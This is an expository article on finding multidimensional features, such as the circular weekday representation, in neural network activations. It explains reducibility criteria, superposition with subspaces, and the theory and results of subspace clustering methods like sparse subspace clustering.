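# Finding multidimensional features in neural activations with subspace clustering methods

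## What a multidimensional feature is

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes one activation per token. Many image models do the same for patches of a picture. An activation with d numbers can be seen as a point in d-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Much of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, consists of working out what these arrows mean. Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its activations, for instance that the text is in French or that the current word names a weekday.

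Researchers have usually looked for each feature along a single direction in activation space, but some features seem to need more than one. The standard example is the day of the week, because the days form a cycle, which does not fit on a line. If a feature occupies a plane, a search for single directions will find pieces of it at best. Subspace clustering, an older set of mathematical methods for sorting data points into low-dimensional flat spaces, looks like a natural way to find the whole feature. Judging whether it works requires a definition of a multidimensional feature, which is not obvious because two directions are enough to describe any plane.

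### Features as directions

The idea of one direction per feature got its best-known statement in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction $w_i$ and the activation is a weighted sum,

$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature i on this input. The route from the input to the value may be as complicated as one likes. Only the last step, from the values to the activation, is a sum. The claim that networks work this way is the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, a researcher can often read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with a suitable direction, and can change the model's behavior by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation.

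A d-dimensional space has only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Superposition is a proposed solution in which features have nearly perpendicular directions and only a few are active at a time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features on one line. One feature adds 1 to the activation and the other subtracts 1, so the sign shows which feature is present. This fails only when both are present and cancel. If each is present independently on one input in a hundred, both are present on one in ten thousand. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store all m and read each one back with a single dot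 product, to within a small error. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In a trained network nobody knows the directions in advance. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the most widely used tool for the job according to Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, learns them from a large collection of activations. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives in the usual form:

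$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder produces a vector z, normally much longer than x, and the function σ (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) helps to keep most of its entries at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each column is a decoder direction, and each entry of z, a latent, sets how much of its column goes into the sum. Training minimizes

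$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_0,$$

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a price λ for every active latent, usually with a smoother penalty in place of the exact count. Nothing in this objective ties one column to another. The SAE has one-dimensional features built into it, and that assumption is the one Fel and colleagues dispute.

### Subspaces, principal components and angles

A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. In three-dimensional space, a line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace, and a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional one. Every subspace is flat and contains the origin.

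Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the flat space that a cloud of points mostly occupies. It subtracts the average point, then finds the direction in which the cloud spreads most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the cloud is shaped like a pancake, the first two directions span its flat face and the third runs through its thickness. Researchers usually use PCA to plot activations that have hundreds or thousands of coordinates in two dimensions.

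One angle describes how two lines are oriented relative to each other, but two planes need two angles. The first is the smallest angle between an arrow in one plane and an arrow in the other. The second is the smallest angle between two more arrows, one from each plane, that are perpendicular to the arrows already chosen. Two neighboring walls of a room share the edge where they meet, so their angles are 0° and 90°. Both angles can be 90° only in a space with at least four dimensions. In four dimensions, for example, the plane of the first two coordinates and the plane of the last two have both angles at 90°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many planes can have both angles close to 90° with one another.

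### Seven days on a circle

If the weekdays lie at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero, then day $k$, counting Monday as 0, has coordinates $(\cos 2\pi k/7,\ \sin 2\pi k/7)$.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Projection onto a direction tilted by 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
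| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.96 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.39 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.48 |

Projecting onto the horizontal axis keeps the first coordinate, x, and discards the second, y. Tuesday then coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday, so the seven days have only four distinct values. This loss matters most in computations, such as finding the next day. Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62, but the day after Tuesday is Wednesday, at −0.22, and the day after Sunday is Monday, at 1.00, so no rule can compute the next day's value from x alone. With both coordinates, rotating the arrow by a seventh of a circle always gives the next day. The new first coordinate is $x\cos(2\pi/7) - y\sin(2\pi/7)$, which depends on y.

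Tilting the direction a little breaks the ties, as the last column shows, so one direction can tell seven exact points apart. But the days now come in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Thursday and Friday are 0.15 apart while Saturday and Sunday are 0.87 apart, so a little noise is enough to confuse Thursday and Friday. If there are also points between the days, such as "late on Tuesday", the ties return whatever the tilt, because a line that cuts through a circle crosses it twice. Identifying the angle, which encodes the day, therefore takes two coordinates.

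### Why not call it two directions?

One could reply that the plane's horizontal axis is one feature and its vertical axis is another, so each feature is still one-dimensional.

Two features can describe this geometry, but it is hard to say what each one represents. The horizontal one would be the cosine of the day's position in the week, which is hardly a property anyone would look for in a text, and axes rotated by 10° would work equally well. Fel and colleagues note that a point in any subspace has as many sets of coordinates as there are rotations of the axes, so they treat the subspace itself as the unit, not a particular basis. The data don't single out a pair either, since both coordinates occur whenever a weekday does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that without further assumptions, no method that learns from reconstruction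 alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

Still, some planes really are two features side by side, and a definition has to tell them from the others. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed one. For them a feature is a function $\mathbf{f}$ that assigns a vector of $d_f$ numbers to every input on which it is active, so that over many inputs the vectors form a cloud. Rotate the cloud, shift it if that helps, and cut its coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift make the two groups independent,

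$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

or make the cloud a mixture,

$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p(a,b),$$

where δ puts all its probability at zero and w lies strictly between 0 and 1. The formula for a mixture uses the letter p loosely. It means that on some share w of the inputs b is zero and only a is active, and that this part of the cloud does not overlap with the rest. A feature that no rotation and shift can break up in either way is irreducible, and that is the sense in which a feature is truly multidimensional.

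A Gaussian cloud fails the test because it can be split into independent parts. Its coordinates may be correlated, but rotating the axes to line up with the cloud removes the correlation, and uncorrelated coordinates of a Gaussian are independent. Engels and colleagues have in mind cases like the latitude and longitude of a place name, which often appear together but are not a single feature. A one-hot code also fails. Suppose a model has one coordinate for each breed of dog, equal to 1 for that breed and 0 otherwise. The poodle coordinate can be separated from the rest because it is zero for every other breed and the other coordinates are all zero for poodles, so the two parts are never active together.

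Points spread evenly around a unit circle form a multidimensional feature. Their coordinates are dependent, since knowing one coordinate $x$ narrows the other down to $\pm\sqrt{1-x^2}$, and they stay dependent under any rotation because rotating the circle leaves it unchanged. The distribution is also not a mixture with a one-dimensional part, because a straight line meets the circle in at most two points, which have zero probability.

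The independence half of the definition has a precedent in statistics. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, introduced irreducible independent subspaces to generalize independent component analysis, which splits data into independent single coordinates. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* then sketched a proof that such a split is unique, meaning that there is one correct list of subspaces to find. The proof applies to splitting the coordinates of an ordinary basis into groups, so it doesn't cover a network in superposition, which has more features than a basis has members.

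### Two indices of reducibility

Real activations never meet such a definition exactly. Taken to the letter it is too strict even for the weekday example: the line through Thursday and Friday holds two of the seven points, so seven exact points count as a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with two numbers. The separability index is

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(a;b),$$

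the smallest mutual information between the two groups over all rotations. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that knowing a reveals about b, and it is zero when they are independent. The ε-mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\ \Pr\left(|u| < \epsilon\, r\right), \qquad u = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c,$$

where u is a point's position along the direction v after a shift by c, and r is the root mean square of u, the square root of the average of $u^2$ over the cloud.

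The index M is the largest share of the cloud's points that a thin straight band can contain, at any angle and position. The factor r ties the band's width to the size of the cloud, and ε sets how thin the band is (0.1 in the test on weekdays). An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

Both numbers are needed to identify a multidimensional feature. With ε at 0.1, a round Gaussian cloud has a mixture index of only 8%, lower than any circle's, and it is the cloud's S of zero that shows it is reducible. Ten equally common dog breeds have a mixture index of 90%. An evenly filled circle has an index of about 22%, because the best band lies along the rim, where the arc runs almost parallel to the band. Seven exact weekdays have an index of 29% and an S of about 1.95 bits. Filling in the gaps between the days therefore makes the circle less of a mixture, and Engels and colleagues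 expect continuity to have the same effect in real models.

On real data they estimate S by trying 1,000 rotation angles and counting points on a 40-by-40 grid, and they find the best band by gradient descent. These procedures handle two-dimensional clouds. For candidates with more dimensions, they score several planes of neighboring principal components and average the results. This approximation could miss structure that needs three dimensions at once.

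A more serious concern is that both indices depend only on the shape of the cloud, and correlated one-dimensional features can produce a shape similar to that of a multidimensional feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives an example using artificial data about months. The data has twelve yes-or-no features, one per month, and no two-dimensional features. Each feature is more likely to be on when a hidden point on a circle is closer to that month's position. Compressing these correlated features into fewer dimensions produces a circle similar to those that Engels and colleagues found in language models. Shi and colleagues conclude that the dimension of the underlying features remains an open question. That seems right, although an irreducible cloud is still evidence for a multidimensional feature.

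Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. They also considered one based on intervention, in which a researcher replaces the part of an activation that lies in some subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt. If the model then gives the other prompt's answer across a whole set of prompts, and no lower-dimensional subspace has the same effect, the dimension of the subspace is the dimension of the representation. They did not adopt this as their main definition because someone has to choose the prompts first, which rules out an unsupervised search.

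### Superposition with subspaces

With irreducible features in hand, the superposition hypothesis needs only a small change. In the version of Engels and colleagues, the activation for an input t is

$$x(t) = \sum_i \mathbf{V}_i\,\mathbf{f}_i(t),$$

a sum over far more features than the space has dimensions. Each $\mathbf{f}_i$ is an irreducible feature of low dimension, zero on most inputs, and the columns of the matrix $\mathbf{V}_i$ span its subspace. Any two of the subspaces are δ-orthogonal, which means that no unit arrow in one has a dot product larger than δ, in absolute value, with a unit arrow in the other. If every feature has one dimension, this is the old hypothesis again. The new one is stricter, because it also says which directions belong together. Several terms of the sum are usually active at once, so an activation need not lie in any single one of the subspaces, whereas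 classical subspace clustering assumes that every data point does.

Engels and colleagues proved that a d-dimensional activation space has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal multidimensional features. The number of δ-orthogonal single directions can grow like $e^{Cd\delta^2}$, with C a constant. For subspaces of dimension up to $d_{\max}$, they constructed about $\frac{1}{d_{\max}}e^{C(d/d_{\max}^2)\delta^2}$. This is still exponential in d, but going from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. Their upper bound is far above this construction, so it is unknown how much the extra dimensions reduce the number of features that fit. If the construction is close to the best possible, training would strongly favor fitting each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

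### Multidimensional does not mean non-linear

Circular features do not entirely contradict the linear representation hypothesis, because a circle, though curved, lies in a flat plane. An early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues set off a discussion of this point. In the published version, they say that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and "non-linear" only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

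In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote that the 2022 definition had combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they are linear in the mathematical sense. Mathematical linearity means that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature up makes it stronger. A multidimensional feature can meet both conditions. On the weekday circle, a strong Tuesday is a longer arrow than a weak Tuesday at the same angle, and moving from Tuesday to Wednesday changes the angle. The representation would be mathematically non-linear if doubling the Tuesday arrow gave Wednesday. Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but that a failure of mathematical linearity would force researchers to reconsider basic questions, such as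 how to think about a network's weights.

Many results that support the linear representation hypothesis therefore do not show that features are one-dimensional. Each day on the circle has its own ray from the origin. A probe for "Tuesday" will find Tuesday's ray, and adding a vector along it will push the activation toward Tuesday, whether the feature is a line or a plane. But a circle has infinitely many such rays, and there is no reason to single out seven unless the model represents nothing between them. Olah suggests checking whether it does. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is more natural to speak of one continuous feature than of several one-dimensional features that happen to occur together.

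## Sparse subspace clustering and when it provably works

Suppose an unlabeled data set contains weekday vectors, which lie in one plane, and month vectors, which lie in another. Finding the two planes is a small case of subspace clustering. In general, N points lie in an n-dimensional space, and each belongs to one of several subspaces, usually of much lower dimension. The task is to find the number of subspaces, their dimensions and orientations, and which points belong to each. This model of the data is called a union of subspaces. Activations that are sums of several features do not fit it, but the methods are easiest to understand on data that do.

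Clustering methods such as k-means group nearby points, but points in the same subspace can be far apart. For example, Monday and Thursday are nearly opposite each other on the weekday circle. If the weekday and month planes are at a small angle, Monday may be much closer to January than to Thursday.

### K-subspaces

Someone who had the labels could run PCA on each group to get its subspace, and someone who had the subspaces could label each point by the nearest one. K-subspaces alternates between these two steps. It starts with K guessed subspaces, assigns every point to the nearest, refits each subspace to its points by PCA (without subtracting the average, since a subspace has to contain the origin), and repeats. *Generalized Low Rank Models* (2014) presents the procedure as k-means with subspaces in place of cluster centers. Both steps work on the same sum,

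$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i \in C_k} \|x_i - U_k U_k^\top x_i\|^2,$$

where $C_k$ is the set of points currently assigned to subspace k, the columns of $U_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, and $U_k U_k^\top x_i$ is the projection of the point onto it. On noise-free data the correct answer brings the sum to zero, however close together the subspaces are.

Neither step can increase the sum, so the procedure converges, but often to a wrong grouping. In *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces*, Lipor, Hong and colleagues (2017) clustered 400 noiseless points from four three-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space. A single random start gave an error of 61%, not much better than guessing. They then ran the procedure from many random starts, counted how often each pair of points landed in the same group, and clustered the points by those counts. The error fell to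 25% with five runs and to zero with 50. A better search method can't remove the difficulty in general, because even approximating the smallest possible sum to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

For some kinds of data, a good start does keep K-subspaces from getting stuck. In *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove this for N points spread at random over the subspaces. If no more than a certain share of the initial labels are wrong, K-subspaces finds the exact answer with high probability in on the order of log log N rounds. To get such a start, they connect every pair of points whose dot product is large in absolute value and partition the resulting graph. In one of their simulations, K-subspaces got stuck from a random start but succeeded from this one. However, the theorem requires the subspace dimension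 to be at least on the order of log N, and the proof for the starting method requires $\log^3 N$. When N is large, this excludes planes, the most common candidates for multidimensional features.

### Writing each point in terms of the others

Sparse subspace clustering needs no initial guess. Elhamifar and Vidal (2009) introduced it in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, and Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) gave the full theory and experiments. The method uses self-expression, which means writing a data point as a combination of other data points. In an n-dimensional space, almost any n other points are enough. But a point in a d-dimensional subspace needs only d others if they come from its own subspace, so a combination with few terms should reveal which points belong to the same subspace.

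Finding the combination with the fewest terms is NP-hard. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore minimize the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, known as the ℓ1 norm, which also favors solutions with many zeros and which standard software can minimize efficiently. For each point $x_i$ they solve

$$\min_c\ \sum_{j \neq i} |c_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i = \sum_{j \neq i} c_j x_j.$$

The condition $j \neq i$ prevents the trivial solution in which the point represents itself. A squared penalty would work less well because it tends to spread small coefficients over many points.

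The weekday circle shows what a solution looks like. If the seven days are the only points in their plane, the cheapest way to write Monday is

$$\text{Monday} = -0.555 \times \text{Thursday} - 0.555 \times \text{Friday},$$

at a cost of 1.11. Tuesday and Sunday, Monday's neighbors, would also do, but at a cost of 1.60. Thursday and Friday are cheaper because they point almost directly away from Monday and a coefficient may be negative. Self-expression therefore links points that share a subspace, whether or not they are near each other or similar in meaning.

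The next step turns the coefficients into a graph. Each data point is a node, and the weight of the edge between points i and j is $|c_{ij}| + |c_{ji}|$, where $c_{ij}$ is the coefficient of point j in the solution for point i. If each point has nonzero coefficients only for points in its own subspace, no edge joins points from different subspaces.

Spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups. Let W be the matrix of edge weights and D the diagonal matrix with each node's total weight. The normalized Laplacian,

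$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\, W D^{-1/2},$$

has one zero eigenvalue for every disconnected piece of the graph. The eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues give each node a short list of new coordinates. After rescaling, nodes in the same piece have identical coordinates and nodes in different pieces have perpendicular ones, so k-means can separate them easily. A few weak edges between the wrong points move these coordinates only slightly, which makes the method tolerant of some mistakes in the self-expression step. The eigenvalues can also supply the number of groups: one counts those near zero, up to the first large gap.

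### Moving objects and faces

Elhamifar and Vidal tested the method on two kinds of data for which geometry or physics predicts a union of subspaces. In motion segmentation, software tracks points on several moving objects through a video, and the task is to sort the points by object. If the camera is well described by an affine model, a point with coordinates p on a rigid object appears in frame f at $A_f p + b_f$, where the 2-by-3 matrix $A_f$ and the shift $b_f$ are the same for every point on that object. Stacking the positions from F frames gives a vector of 2F numbers,

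$$y = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 & b_1 \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ A_F & b_F \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} p \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has four columns, so all the tracks from one object lie in a subspace of at most four dimensions.

The Hopkins 155 data set contains 120 videos with two motions and 35 with three. The videos average about 30 frames, so a track has about 60 coordinates. Sparse subspace clustering mislabeled an average of 1.52% of the tracks in videos with two motions, 4.40% in videos with three, and 2.18% overall. It made no mistakes in more than half of the videos. The best competitor was a version of low-rank representation, which penalizes the rank of the whole coefficient matrix rather than the size of individual coefficients. Its overall error was 2.56%, but it did slightly better on videos with three motions, at 4.03%. Every method received the correct number of motions, so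 these results do not test whether the methods can find that number.

For faces, the prediction comes from optics, since images of a matte object in a fixed pose lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace, whatever the lighting. The Extended Yale B data set has 64 frontal images of each of 38 people under different lighting. Elhamifar and Vidal shrank these images to 48 by 42 pixels, or 2,016 coordinates, and added a term to the optimization to absorb the large errors that shadows and highlights cause in a few pixels. The table gives the average percentage of images that each method assigned to the wrong person. Local subspace affinity compares the flat pieces that best fit each point's nearest neighbors.

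| People | Sparse subspace clustering | Low-rank representation, post-processed | Local subspace affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.86 | 2.54 | 32.80 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 4.21 | 52.29 |
| 5 | 4.31 | 6.90 | 58.02 |
| 8 | 5.85 | 14.34 | 59.19 |
| 10 | 10.94 | 22.92 | 60.42 |

Local comparison does badly because an image's nearest neighbors are often images of other people under similar lighting.

Both data sets fit the model closely, motions more so than faces. In PCA, a typical motion has substantial spread in four directions and almost none in the rest. For the images of one face, the spread drops sharply after about nine directions and then fades gradually. When Elhamifar and Vidal cleaned up each person's images separately, which requires knowing the labels, the error for ten people fell from 10.94% to 0.89%, so most of the mistakes on faces came from departures from the subspaces. Every track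 also belongs to one object and every image shows one person, which is perhaps more important for a comparison with activations.

### Independent and disjoint subspaces

A guarantee for self-expression is a proof that each point's nonzero coefficients all fall on points from its own subspace. *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2011) calls this the subspace detection property. Wang and colleagues note that this property does not quite guarantee correct clustering, because the points of one subspace may still form several disconnected pieces.

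The simplest case is a set of independent subspaces, whose dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they jointly span. Three lines in three-dimensional space are independent if they do not lie in one plane. For independent subspaces, Elhamifar and Vidal prove that self-expression is correct as long as the remaining points in each subspace still span it when the point being expressed is left out. The result does not depend on the angles between the subspaces or on how the points are otherwise distributed.

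To prove this, write a point x from subspace S as a + b, where a is the part built from other points in S and b is the part built from points in all the other subspaces. Then b = x − a, so b lies in S. But b also lies in the span of the other subspaces, which meets S only at the origin because the subspaces are independent. So b is zero, and setting any nonzero coefficients on points outside S to zero still gives x while lowering the ℓ1 norm.

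Independence is hard to satisfy when there are many subspaces. An n-dimensional space can contain at most n/2 independent planes, but under the superposition hypothesis, networks can represent more features than that.

Elhamifar and Vidal also treat disjoint subspaces, any two of which meet only at the origin. Three different lines in a plane are disjoint but not independent, so a point on one line can also be written as a combination of points on the other two. They show that self-expression succeeds for every point of a subspace S, including points outside the data set, exactly when every nonzero vector that lies both in S and in the span of the other subspaces has a smaller minimum ℓ1 norm of coefficients when written using the data in S than when written using the rest of the data.

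That condition is exact but hard to check, so they derive a simpler one that is sufficient. For points of length 1 and a subspace $S_i$ of dimension d, it is

$$\max_{Y}\ \sigma_{\min}(Y) > \sqrt{d}\ \max_{j \neq i} \cos\theta_{ij}.$$

Here Y ranges over matrices whose columns are d linearly independent data points from $S_i$. Its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(Y)$, is at most 1, and equals 1 when the points are perpendicular to each other. The angle $\theta_{ij}$ is the smallest principal angle between $S_i$ and $S_j$.

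Since the left side cannot exceed 1, the cosine has to be below $1/\sqrt{d}$. Planes must be more than 45° apart, four-dimensional subspaces more than 60° and nine-dimensional ones more than 70°. The angles in real data are much smaller. The smallest angle between two motions in Hopkins 155 is always below 10°, and between two faces it is between 10° and 20°. Independence more plausibly explains the good results, because three motions span at most 12 of about 60 dimensions, and ten faces span about 90 of 2,016.

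### Subspaces that intersect

The smallest angle between two subspaces that share a direction is zero, so they can't satisfy the angle condition. Soltanolkotabi and Candès proved that self-expression can still succeed. They used a dual certificate, a vector whose existence proves that a proposed solution is optimal.

Take all points to have length 1, and let ν be a vector whose dot product with every data point other than $x_i$ is between −1 and 1. For any way of writing $x_i$ as a combination of the others,

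$$\nu \cdot x_i = \sum_{j \neq i} c_j\,(\nu \cdot x_j) \le \sum_{j \neq i} |c_j|.$$

So $\nu \cdot x_i$ is a lower bound on the objective for any choice of points. By linear programming duality, the largest such bound equals the minimum of the objective.

Now suppose we solve the problem using only the other points in $x_i$'s own subspace. By duality, there is a vector ν in that subspace for which $\nu \cdot x_i$ equals the smallest possible ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. If the dot product of ν with every point from the other subspaces is strictly between −1 and 1, any combination that equals $x_i$ and uses one of those points has coefficients with an ℓ1 norm strictly greater than $\nu \cdot x_i$. The best solution to the full problem therefore uses only points from $x_i$'s own subspace.

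Whether those dot products are small enough depends on the length of ν. Let P be the smallest convex shape that contains the other points in the subspace and their negatives. The inradius r is the radius of the largest ball, within the subspace, that fits inside P. It is close to 1 when the points cover all directions well and small when they are concentrated around a line. The point at distance r from the origin in the direction of ν lies in P, and its dot product with ν is $r\|\nu\|$. No point of P has a dot product with ν above 1, so $\|\nu\| \le 1/r$.

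Let v be ν scaled to length 1, which Soltanolkotabi and Candès call the dual direction of $x_i$. For a point x in another subspace,

$$|\nu \cdot x| = \|\nu\|\,|v \cdot x| \le \frac{|v \cdot x|}{r}.$$

Their deterministic theorem guarantees that self-expression is correct for every point if each subspace's incoherence μ is smaller than its inradius, whichever of the subspace's points is left out. The incoherence is the largest value of |v · x| over the subspace's dual directions v and all data points x outside the subspace. Despite the name, a large μ means that the subspaces are close.

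This theorem covers every case that the angle condition covers, and more. The angle condition compares all directions in two subspaces, including any they share, while incoherence involves only the data points and the dual directions, which may all lie well away from the intersection. Computing the inradius is NP-hard in general, but someone who has the labels can find each ν and check its dot products directly.

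In a simulation with two ten-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space and 200 random points on each, self-expression was correct when the subspaces shared up to three dimensions. The final clustering had no errors when they shared up to six, because spectral clustering still worked despite some wrong edges. A point exactly on the intersection would belong to both subspaces, but random points almost never fall there.

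### Affinity and the number of points

Incoherence depends on details of the data that nobody knows in advance. Soltanolkotabi and Candès therefore also consider fixed subspaces with points scattered uniformly at random on each. What matters then is the affinity of two subspaces, which combines all their principal angles. For two subspaces of dimension d,

$$\text{aff}(S_k, S_\ell) = \sqrt{\cos^2\theta_1 + \dots + \cos^2\theta_d}.$$

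Dividing the affinity by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the normalized affinity, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have a normalized affinity of 0.32, although their smallest angle is zero.

If each subspace has ρd + 1 points and there are N points in all, self-expression is correct with high probability provided that

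$$\frac{\text{aff}(S_k, S_\ell)}{\sqrt{d}} < \frac{c\,\sqrt{\log\rho}}{4\sqrt{2}\,(2\log N + a)}$$

for every pair of subspaces. Here c depends on ρ and is at most $1/\sqrt{8}$, and a larger value of a makes failure less likely.

The result comes from bounding the two sides of the deterministic condition. The inradius of random points is at least about $\sqrt{\log\rho}/\sqrt{d}$, so it grows slowly as points are added. The incoherence is at most about $\log N$ times the affinity, divided by $d$. This is because a random point and a random dual direction rarely both align with the direction in which the subspaces are closest. A few small angles therefore matter little when $d$ is large and most of the other angles are wide.

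If the subspaces are random as well, self-expression works for dimensions up to a fixed fraction of n, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the angle condition only covers dimensions up to the order of $\sqrt{n}$. Soltanolkotabi and Candès simulated 20 random subspaces of a 50-dimensional space. Self-expression was correct when each subspace had five dimensions, even though the dimensions added up to 100 and the subspaces were therefore far from independent. With 25 dimensions each, self-expression was no longer exact, but the eigenvalue gap still gave the correct number of subspaces.

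For planes, the affinity theorem guarantees almost nothing. Increasing ρ beyond $e^{d/2}$, which is about 2.7 when d is 2, does not improve the guarantee. With ρ capped at this value, the guaranteed probability of success is at most $1 - N e^{-\sqrt{\rho}\,d}$, which is negative for more than 27 points. The deterministic theorem is much more useful because the inradius approaches 1 as points fill in a circle.

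The $\ell_1$ norm of a point's self-expression coefficients can also identify points that belong to no subspace. This norm is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ for a point in a $d$-dimensional subspace and on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ for a random point in the whole $n$-dimensional space, up to logarithmic factors. Soltanolkotabi and Candès mixed 2,000 points from 80 five-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space with 2,000 random outliers, and a threshold on the norm separated the two groups perfectly.

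### Two planes at a small angle

A pair of planes in four dimensions shows how differently these conditions can behave. Let $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4$ be the coordinate directions. One plane is the span of $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the other is the span of

$$u_1 = \cos t\; e_1 + \sin t\; e_3, \qquad u_2 = \cos t\; e_2 + \sin t\; e_4.$$

The dot products $e_1 \cdot u_1$ and $e_2 \cdot u_2$ are both $\cos t$, and $e_1 \cdot u_2$ and $e_2 \cdot u_1$ are zero. Both principal angles are therefore $t$, the affinity is $\sqrt{2}\cos t$, and the normalized affinity is $\cos t$. In this example, each plane contains seven points on a circle, at the angles of the weekdays, with Monday at $e_1$ in the first plane and at $u_1$ in the second.

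Exact self-expression does not change as t shrinks toward zero. For every t above zero, the two planes are independent because together they span all four dimensions. Any combination of points from the tilted plane that doesn't sum to zero has components along $e_3$ and $e_4$, which no point in the first plane can cancel. Even when t is a thousandth of a degree, Monday is still −0.555 times the sum of Thursday and Friday. At t = 0 the planes coincide, so they can't be separated.

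The other theorems don't show this because their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For these points, the angle condition holds only when $t$ is above 51.4°. The dual direction of Monday is Monday itself, so the incoherence is $\cos t$. The inradius is $\cos(180°/7) = 0.90$, so the deterministic theorem covers angles above 25.7°.

The correct answer does become fragile. When t is 1°, the two Mondays are only about 0.017 apart, so a method that tolerates errors of that size can replace one with the other using coefficients with an ℓ1 norm of 1, which is less than 1.11. *Robust subspace clustering* (Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès, 2013) extends the theory to noisy data, where such tolerance is unavoidable.

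Adding a third plane makes exact self-expression fail too. Let it be the span of $e_3$ and $e_4$, again with seven points, one of them at $e_3$. The three planes are disjoint but no longer independent, since their dimensions add up to six in a four-dimensional space. Monday now has another representation,

$$e_1 = \frac{1}{\cos t}\,u_1 - \tan t\; e_3,$$

which uses only points from the other two planes and costs $(1 + \sin t)/\cos t$.

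| Angle t | Normalized affinity of the close pair | Cost from Monday's own plane | Cost from the other two planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.866 | 1.110 | 1.732 |
| 10° | 0.985 | 1.110 | 1.192 |
| 5° | 0.996 | 1.110 | 1.091 |
| 1° | 0.9998 | 1.110 | 1.018 |

Below about 6°, writing Monday in terms of points from the wrong planes gives a smaller ℓ1 norm, and all of Monday's coefficients move to those points at once. For points in the tilted plane, this happens below 6.7°. More data greatly lowers the angle at which the method fails. With 71 evenly spaced points on each circle, the ℓ1 norm using Monday's own plane drops to 1.001, and self-expression stays correct down to about 0.06°.

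Soltanolkotabi and Candès simulated the same arrangement with three 20-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space, using a range of principal angles. With 65 random points per subspace, the clustering was perfect at a normalized affinity of 0.9. Their theorem for random points guarantees success in that setting only when the affinity is below 0.007, so it is more useful for understanding how affinity, dimension and the number of points trade off than for predicting when the method fails.

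## How the guarantees change with noise, greedy search and large data

When noise moves every data point slightly, the other weekdays no longer combine to give exactly Monday. Exact self-expression then either has no solution or uses many points from other subspaces to reproduce the noise. A method for real data therefore has to accept an inexact combination, and we need to know how much noise it can tolerate.

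### Self-expression with errors

The standard remedy is the lasso, a form of regression that trades squared error against the size of the coefficients. For each noisy point $y_i$ it minimizes

$$\tfrac12\Big\|y_i - \sum_{j\neq i} c_j y_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j\neq i} |c_j|.$$

If λ is small, the solution fits the noise with points from the wrong subspaces. If λ is large, points have too few links to keep a cluster connected, and above a certain value every coefficient is zero.

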